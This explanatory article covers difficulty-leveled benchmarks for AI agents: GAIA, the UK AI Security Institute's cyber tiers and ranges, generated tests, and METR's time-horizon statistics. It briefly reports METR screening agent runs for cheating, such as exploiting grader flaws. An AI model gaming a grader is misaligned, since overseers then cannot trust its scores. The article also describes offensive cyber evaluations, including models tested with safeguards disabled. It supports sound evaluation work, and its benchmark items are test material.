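# Tests with difficulty levels for AI agents, and the baselines they are compared with

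## What a leveled test is and why one level is not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers test an agent by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. In a leveled test, they also sort the tasks by difficulty into levels, or tiers, and report a success rate for each.

A test without levels clearly distinguishes agents only while their ability is close to the difficulty of the tasks. Agents well above that difficulty all score near 100%, and agents well below it all score near zero, however much they differ from one another.

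### One task, from instructions to score

GAIA is a 466-question test of general-purpose AI assistants. One question comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks, in dollars with two decimal places. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) show in *GAIA* how GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered it. The instructions asked for the answer as a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. GPT-4 wrote Python to open the file and then add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda. Its final answer, $89706.00, matched the answer key's 89706.00 and counted as correct.

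The model here is GPT-4. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions; here it executed the Python and returned the results. The task is the question, with its file and its criterion for success. The grader checks whether the answer meets that criterion. GAIA's grader is a small program that compares the final answer with the answer key, ignoring differences in format, while other tests use people or a second model. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Because a model can behave differently each time, evaluators often make several runs per task. The success rate is the share of runs that pass.

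GAIA's grader checks only the final answer, so an agent that reached 89706.00 by a faulty method would pass too. When a task requires the agent to change something, the grader needs to inspect the change. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for software teams, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

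A success rate depends on both the model and the scaffold. The scaffold's effect can be large or small, and a single score isn't enough to tell which. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions. One scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting, and the other two added a separate planning stage. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart on GAIA's middle level. That figure excludes runs that a software defect may have spoiled. If they are included, with errors counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The planning stage may not explain the whole gap, because the plain loop also had different web tools. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 to 6 points. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% on GAIA with one scaffold and 49.7% with another.

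A score also depends on how many attempts at each task are counted. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports a re-grading of 803 stored GAIA runs from Leni, a commercial agent. An earlier total of 77.6% combined the best of three attempts on the easiest level with single attempts on the middle one. With one attempt per task throughout, the total was 75.2%.

### Why tasks near 50% success are worth the most

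When an agent completes a task that is far too easy for it, the evaluator learns very little, because a much weaker agent would have completed it too. A failure on a hopelessly hard task is equally uninformative. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, describe this with the logistic curve. In its simplest form the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the test taker and b the difficulty of the task, both on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. One unit of extra ability raises it to 73%, a gain of 23 points. But if the agent is already four units above the task, P is 98%, and the next unit adds about one point. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

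To get back from a success rate p to a position on the ability scale, one takes the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), whose unit is the logit. With n independent runs, the standard error of the estimated log-odds, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is approximately

1 / sqrt(n p (1 − p))

In *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, Linacre (2006) calls p(1 − p) the information in one response, where p is the probability that the response is correct. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%.

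If two agents with 100 runs each score 50% and 75%, their log-odds are 0 and 1.10. The standard errors are 0.20 and 0.23, which combine (as the square root of the sum of squares) to 0.31 for the difference. The agents are therefore about 3.6 standard errors apart, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Two agents that score 97% and 99% have log-odds of 3.48 and 4.60. The difference of 1.12 is about the same as for the first pair, because in both pairs the better agent has about three times the odds of success. But the standard errors are now 0.59 and 1.01, or 1.16 for the difference, so the gap, which comes from only two runs out of a hundred, is less than one standard error.

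The following table shows the same formula's results for a single agent. The last column gives the number of runs needed to reduce the standard error to 0.2 logits.

| Success rate | Log-odds | Information per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 134 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 0.029 | 860 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 2,526 |

Near the top of the scale, the percentage score becomes more exact but the estimate of ability becomes less exact, because a wide range of abilities is squeezed into a few percentage points. Winsteps' *Standard errors*, a page from the manual of a measurement program, gives the example of a 90% rate from 100 observations, which has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 6 points. At 50%, the interval would be about plus or minus 10 points. With the same 100 observations, however, the standard error of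 the ability estimate is 0.33 logits at 90% and 0.20 at 50%.

The formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Sample Size and Item Calibration*, a note from the same field, gives a rule of thumb of at least 8 correct and 8 incorrect responses, but an agent that succeeds in 97 or 99 of 100 runs has only 3 failures or 1. If it succeeds in all 100, the log-odds are infinite.

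Evaluators could in principle distinguish high-scoring agents by making more runs. If runs were independent, about 1,400 per agent would separate 97% from 99% as clearly as 100 runs separate 50% from 75%. But repeated attempts at one question are not independent evidence about other questions, so Starace, who made three attempts per question, kept the three together as a block when estimating the error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Repetition can measure the first almost exactly and still leave the second uncertain. Near 100%, even a few errors in the answer key can also outweigh the difference between two agents.

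### Ceilings, floors and the use of several levels

A test cannot separate the best agents if they all score near its ceiling, which is called saturation, or separate any agents if they all score near its floor. Anthropic warns in its guide that near the ceiling, large improvements in capability show up as small increases in score. It also warns that if a strong current model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken.

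The most useful tasks therefore change as agents improve. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. It then simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult by the end. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other language-model tests, where a large fraction of questions carried almost no estimated information, especially for the weakest and strongest models.

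A designer who has only one level must choose when it will be useful. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise starting a new test where the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, and they consider a test already dead if those models score 80% at release. Starting low makes sense if the test is meant to last. But by the arithmetic above, such a test is of little use at release and becomes useful only once agents have improved. With several levels, the designer doesn't have to choose, because an easier level can be useful now and a harder one later.

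This happened with GAIA, an early agent test with levels. In 2023, GPT-4 with tools scored at most 30% on Level 1 and 0% on Level 3, so nearly all the information about it came from the easier questions. By October 2026, the stronger of two agents in *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) scored 87%, 76% and 58% on the three levels of the public question set. Scores on Level 1 were approaching the ceiling, and Level 3, once useless for comparing agents, now gave the most information per run.

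Splitting a test into levels leaves fewer tasks in each. GAIA's public set has 53 questions at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and only 26 at Level 3. Level 3 now has the right difficulty, but too few questions to measure an agent's success rate precisely or compare agents reliably. Leni completed 15 of the 26 (58%), with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 75%. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, the two agents were more than 11 percentage points apart on Level 3, but this amounts to three questions and was not statistically significant.

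A level is less useful once scores reach its ceiling, but it can still detect regressions. Anthropic recommends that software teams keep running tasks their agent nearly always completes, because a sudden drop in the score signals that a change has broken something.

### Whether the score measures the intended ability

How precisely a test measures an agent is a separate question from what it measures. Evaluators usually want to know about a general ability, such as coding or reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct, the social scientists' word for something nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people say it measures. As *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes, formal assessments of construct validity come from psychological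 testing, where researchers also could not directly measure traits such as personality.

The textbook chapter *Validity*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a coding test that gives almost the same ranking every time but leads to the wrong conclusion. Its tasks came from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the test measures memory for particular solutions. This is contamination, the exposure of an agent to test tasks or answers during training or the test itself. More runs would only measure that memory more precisely. Difficulty levels offer little protection either, because a task labeled hard is easy for an agent that has seen the answer.

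As a precaution, GAIA's designers wrote questions whose answers were unlikely to appear in plain text on the web, and they kept the answers to 300 of them private. Even so, GPT-4 without a browser solved some questions for which people had needed to browse, mostly because it had memorized facts needed to reach the answers. This weakens a claim about skill at web browsing much more than a claim about how well the assistant answers questions by any means. More generally, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability.

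### Who assigns the levels, and what the score is compared with

The logistic curve requires a difficulty for every task. Designers can judge difficulty themselves, as GAIA's did from the number of steps and tools that people needed. Evaluators can also time people at the tasks. METR, an evaluation organization, does this and reports an agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A third method estimates difficulty without human data, from which agents solved which tasks. It uses item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the logistic curve.

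Methods of rating difficulty can disagree. NIST used the answers of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. One possible reason is that models and people find different questions hard, but NIST also allows that the labels may have been inaccurate even for people.

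To judge whether a score is good, evaluators need a baseline, a reference performance on the same tasks. The choice of baseline doesn't depend on how the levels were assigned. Mialon and colleagues used two for GAIA. The first was human performance. The people who checked the questions answered 92% of them correctly, typically taking 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. The second was a search engine. The researchers typed in each question and looked for the answer on the first page of results. This worked for some Level 1 questions but failed on harder ones, so success on Level 1 doesn't always show that an agent can work through many steps. Earlier agents can also serve as a baseline. A score of 58% on Level 3 is far above GPT-4's zero in 2023 but well below the 92% that people achieved across the whole test.

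## Levels set by the judgment of test designers

The most direct way to give a test levels is for its designers to decide how hard each task is. To do this consistently, they need a rule, which can be based on the number of steps a task takes, the kind of person who could do it or, when a program generates the tasks, the program's settings.

Mialon and colleagues sorted GAIA's questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools their annotators needed when writing them. A Level 1 question generally takes at most five steps and at most one tool. A Level 2 question takes roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. A Level 3 question can take any number of steps and tools.

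Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability q^n. If q is 95%, this is 77% for 5 steps, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20. An agent that repairs some of its mistakes will do better. The formula also treats all steps as equally hard, which they aren't. GAIA's designers partly allowed for this by letting a question with fewer than ten steps go into Level 3 if it required complex web navigation.

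A step count reflects how the annotator reached the answer, but an agent may reach it differently. Mialon and colleagues note that different combinations of capabilities work equally well for most of the questions. An agent might, for example, write a short program to fetch five web pages that a person would open one by one.

### The four levels of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its "narrow" cyber tasks are self-contained capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The exercises cover several skills, including cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs.

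In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the following definitions. The task counts cover only the 70 of the suite's 96 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons with older models.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background (a data analyst, for example) but little cybersecurity | 18 |
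| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes the apprentice level as less than one year of experience, while the later post gives one to three years. The level definitions also don't specify what share of people with the stated experience would succeed.

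OpenAI used a similar scheme for its own collection of public capture-the-flag exercises, with high school, collegiate and professional levels. An in-house cybersecurity expert judged which level of knowledge each exercise required. For the upper two levels, the solution also had to chain at least two steps of exploitation, and copying a textbook example could not be enough. Outsiders can check these conditions more easily than a judgment about years of experience.

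Success rates have risen at all of AISI's levels. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier. At the apprentice level, according to AISI, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time, on average, two years later. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested for OpenAI in the same month, reached 100% on the lower-difficulty tasks.

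OpenAI's account of AISI's tests includes margins of error for the expert level. It also reports the success rate of a single attempt separately from the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Single attempt | At least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% (no margin stated) | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 points | 90.5% ± 12.9 points |
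| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 points | 71.4% ± 19.8 points |

The margins are wide because there are few expert tasks. The full suite probably has 21 of them, since GPT-5.5's 90.5% is 19 out of 21, GPT-5.4's 71.4% is 15 out of 21, and standard 95% confidence intervals for those counts match both margins. Each task would then be worth almost five points. GPT-5.5's 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 on single attempts is only about 1.1 standard errors if their results are treated as independent, though a task-by-task comparison might be more precise because both models attempted the same tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are only six points apart. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, but its lead was within the margin of error.

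The rise from zero to about 70% in a year is much too large to be chance, though some of it may come from a higher limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026 AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two upper ones. AISI's results with the higher limit start with models from August 2025, so the earlier zeros probably come from runs with a lower one.

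The best models have reached the ceiling on the lower levels, so AISI has turned to longer exercises called cyber ranges. A range is a simulated network that the agent must attack from start to finish through many linked steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, tested before its release, succeeded in 1 of 10.

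AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The two GPT-6 models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The pass rate therefore distinguishes the GPT-6 models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but not from each other.

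### Levels produced by a task generator

If a program generates the tasks, a designer can make them harder by changing the program's settings. *Agentick* (Berseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made up of 37 games on a two-dimensional grid, with tasks such as finding a way through a maze, pushing boxes onto targets or remembering a sequence. Each game has four presets: easy, medium, hard and expert. In a game about locked doors, the higher presets have a larger grid and more pairs of keys and doors, and they require more backtracking. In a game about moving obstacles, the higher presets have more obstacles, which also move faster.

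A preset fixes the range of the settings, and a random seed determines the layout. The official evaluation uses 25 seeds for each game at each level, or 3,700 episodes per agent. The generator can produce new layouts at the same settings, so an agent can't simply memorize the solutions. AISI's experts, by contrast, have to write each new task and judge its difficulty before adding it to a level.

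Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, replace the presets with a formula. Their 42 tasks ask an agent to read, repair or write the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine its behavior, without training it. The size of a task at level L is

v(L) = v0 × g^L

where v0 is a starting size and g the factor by which the size grows from one level to the next. In one task the agent looks for "dead" neurons, which can be removed because they never become active. At level 1 it has to trace the network's logic through 3 hidden layers and at level 2 through 9, so g is 3 and v0 is 1. Level 3 would have 27 layers, but the task is currently capped at 24.

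Marasini and colleagues chose exponential growth to keep the test from saturating as models improve. That works only if difficulty grows with size. A program that an agent writes to analyze 3 layers may also work on 9, so the higher level would take more computing but hardly any more skill. They ran all agents only at the default level, so their published results don't show whether difficulty grows with size.

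### Checking the order of the levels

A designer can check the levels by running several agents on all of them and seeing whether success falls from each level to the next. Berseth and colleagues did this with four agents. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-4B are language models that were not trained on the games. SFT-250k is Qwen3.5-4B after training on 250,000 example moves from programs that solve the games. PPO learned from scratch by trial and error, with a separate network for each game at each level.

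| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| PPO | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| SFT-250k | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| Mean | 54.8% | 33.4% | 21.5% | 17.3% |

Every agent's success rate falls at each step up in difficulty. This is good evidence for the overall order of the levels, particularly because PPO learned so differently from the other agents. The evidence is weaker for the last step, from hard to expert, where Qwen3.5-4B's results differ by 1.2 points. With 925 episodes per level, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, even assuming all episodes are independent.

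The steps between levels are also unequal. In log-odds, the mean falls by 0.88 from easy to medium, by 0.61 from medium to hard and by only 0.27 from hard to expert. The level names show only the order of difficulty, so an agent that moves up from medium to hard has not necessarily improved as much as one that moves up from easy to medium. The ranking of the agents also depends on the level. PPO is 11 points ahead of GPT-5 mini on easy but behind it on the other three levels.

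An average over 37 games can follow the intended order of difficulty even when some of the individual games do not. A label such as "hard" also means only a harder version of the same game, so it is not comparable across games. Berseth and colleagues ran three of the cheaper language models on the hard preset. All three completed 96% to 100% of the episodes of a game about discovering how tools combine, but none completed an episode in any of five reasoning games, including one about coloring a graph. To make the labels comparable across games, a designer would have to choose each game's settings by looking at results.

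Such a check can't show which of two levels is harder if the agent solves every task at both. GPT-5.5's results confirm that AISI's expert tasks are harder for it than the rest, but it scored 100% on the lower-difficulty tasks, so AISI needs its results from weaker models to show whether practitioner tasks are harder than apprentice tasks. GAIA's three levels pass the check for agents of very different strength. GPT-4 did worse on Level 3 than on Level 1 in 2023, and so did the much stronger agents of October 2026.

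A low score at the top level can also mean that the tasks are broken or impossible. Both generated tests therefore come with solutions. Berseth and colleagues wrote a program for each game that solves it nearly optimally in most cases. Marasini and colleagues required a reference solution that scores at least 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1 and beats a simple baseline by at least 0.2. At the default level, 39 of their 42 tasks met this requirement. But only half of the reference solutions use only what the agent may use. The others needed privileged access, for example to fit the network to sample data, so they prove that a solution exists but not that an agent could find it under the rules.

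### What an "expert" label means for an agent

An experience label describes how hard a task is for people. People learn a field in a fairly predictable order, so beginners usually fail tasks that need ten years of experience. Agents acquire their skills differently, so the same tasks may not be hard for them. AISI's post on time horizons, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

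The results in that post are a good example. AISI's narrow suite includes six tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Yet in an earlier test, it had failed a third of its attempts at expert-level tasks with 50 million tokens. Assuming that neither the suite nor the model changed much between the two tests, the expert tasks that GPT-5.5 failed must be among those that take people less than eight hours, so something other than length made them hard for it.

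The labels still seem to predict the average difficulty of a group of tasks reasonably well, but the difficulty of any single task rather poorly. If experience had no connection with what agents find difficult, success would not have risen first at the lower levels and only later at the expert level. In some tests even the averages may be unreliable, since NIST found that question writers' labels in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the difficulty for language models.

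### What a pass supports

GPT-5.5 completed two-thirds of its attempts at about 21 self-contained exercises that AISI judged to need more than ten years of experience, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Saying that GPT-5.5 has expert-level cyber skills would be a much larger claim. A person who can do the expert exercises has usually picked up many other abilities in those ten years, such as planning a long operation or recognizing which leads are worth pursuing. The "expert" label doesn't show whether an agent has them too.

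In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 saturated the professional-level exercises. OpenAI also gave it the much more open-ended task of looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The model kept up research campaigns over several days and found credible leads, but it did not independently produce a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue in depth and how to develop them. Professional-level exercises can't test that judgment if they point the agent at a weakness that is known to be there.

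Two agents can also perform similarly at every level but differ on longer tasks. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

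The significance of a pass also depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.5's 90.5% applies to someone who can try five times and recognize a success, as an attacker often can. If a single failure would be serious, 66.7% is the better guide.

A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the agent might have succeeded with a different setup. Two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold raised its score on AISI's development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The larger token budgets also helped, and AISI told OpenAI that performance on the narrow tasks was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

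## Levels set by how long people take

Human working time shows how far apart two difficulty levels are, which labels such as "apprentice" and "expert" do not. If one task takes a skilled person ten minutes and another takes ten hours, the second is sixty times as long, and other researchers can check the figure by timing more people. METR's time horizon uses this approach. Each task's level is the time people need for it, and an agent's horizon is a length of time on the same scale.

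### From timed people to a fitted curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. The shortest 66 are single steps of a programmer's work, such as picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds). Most of the others come from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). Seven more, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. A program grades every task.

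METR hired people to do most of the tasks and timed them. These baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People often failed the longer tasks, and only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

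The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. One very slow person therefore has less influence on the result. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human time to use.

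The agents then attempt each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models, staff first choose and adjust a scaffold on a separate small set of tasks. After the runs, they check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grader. They use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before METR settles the scores.

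What remains is a table of successes and failures with a human time for each task. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

logit p = a − b log2(t)

Here logit p is the log-odds of success, and t is the human time in minutes. The number a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because log2(1) is zero. The number b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. This is the logistic curve from item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is based on human time instead of the agents' results.

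Suppose the fit gives a = 4 and b = 0.8. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so log2(t) = 4 / 0.8 = 5, and the 50% horizon is 2^5 = 32 minutes. At 80% success the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, so log2(t) = (4 − 1.386) / 0.8 = 3.27, and the 80% horizon is about 9.6 minutes. The predicted success rate on a 64-minute task, twice the 50% horizon, is 31%.

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

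Some tasks are closely related, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four similar tasks therefore counts as two. To get a margin of error, Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled the families, the tasks within them and the runs, then refitted the curve, and repeated this 10,000 times. The errors were large for any single model but highly correlated between models, because a sample with easier tasks raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

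### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original study, lists this misreading first in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026). According to METR, when agents succeed they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps and look fewer things up.

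A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, all of a model's runs at a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, they do in 83%.

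A second attempt would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 75% if the attempts were independent coin tosses, but by much less if most of the failures are on tasks the agent never solves.

### The suites and the trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

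By the end of 2025 the suite had too few long tasks for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
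| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite has 31 long tasks, more than twice as many as the old one, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The long tasks are the ones that now separate the best models, and they have the fewest measured times.

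The change of suite also made progress since 2023 look faster, because it lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. METR switched to different testing software at the same time, but when it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, each model's horizon barely changed (o3's was 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other). Most of the shift must therefore come from the tasks, so a doubling time depends on the suite as well as the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

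In November 2026 METR moved to a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the original study's 207-day doubling time. Kwa had already estimated a similar pace for the nine months after the original study, when horizons grew about sixfold, doubling every three and a half months.

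The 27 hours equal about three and a half working days, though press accounts such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) call them "a full working week". Faisal also writes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the problem with the long tasks in the January suite remains.

Forecasts for 2026 show that this scale is hard to predict, even for people who work with it. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure is much nearer to the January guess. But Cotra's forecast was for tasks like those in the older suite, and an hour on the new suite may not be equally hard for an agent.

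### Horizons for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 post on cyber capability uses the same approach for its narrow cybersecurity tasks but reports 80% horizons. These aren't comparable with METR's headline numbers, which are 50% horizons. On METR's tasks, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% alone makes a horizon four to six times shorter.

GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks, so the data can't put an upper limit on its horizon, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. The estimate also depends on the token budget, because the usual cap limited GPT-5.5's performance on one of the six. AISI's figures are better evidence that cyber horizons are rising than of how long the longest feasible attack is.

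### Whether human time tracks difficulty for agents

Setting levels by human time assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. This is generally true of METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and a correlation over such a wide range can be strong even if human time barely predicts success within some part of it.

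Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the models. Then they fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI model. METR's method in effect assumes that this curve is a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but it is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 3.

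A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Where the curve is flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot, which may also explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed the suite.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every family. Their two statistical models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

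They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, rescaled but not converted into minutes. Oddly, the result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may be a very good record of general ability on these tasks, though its units may be slightly wrong in places.

For anyone who wants to express ability in an outside unit such as human time, Nguyen and Fithian give a checklist, which in plainer words asks:

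1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability enough to describe the results?
3. Does the unit mean the same thing on every task, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict which tasks the models will solve?
5. Does an equal step in the unit mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

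They tested only the last two questions and assumed the answer to the others was yes. On METR's software tasks, human time passes the prediction test overall but fails the equal-steps test between 2 and 30 minutes. They also note that the line may not be straight beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks.

Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of AI success, as two studies cited by Nguyen and Fithian found. In 2025, Kwa and Cheng applied METR's method to other fields and found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. In April 2026, Mertens and colleagues reported that human time was a weak predictor on a broad range of tasks from the labor market.

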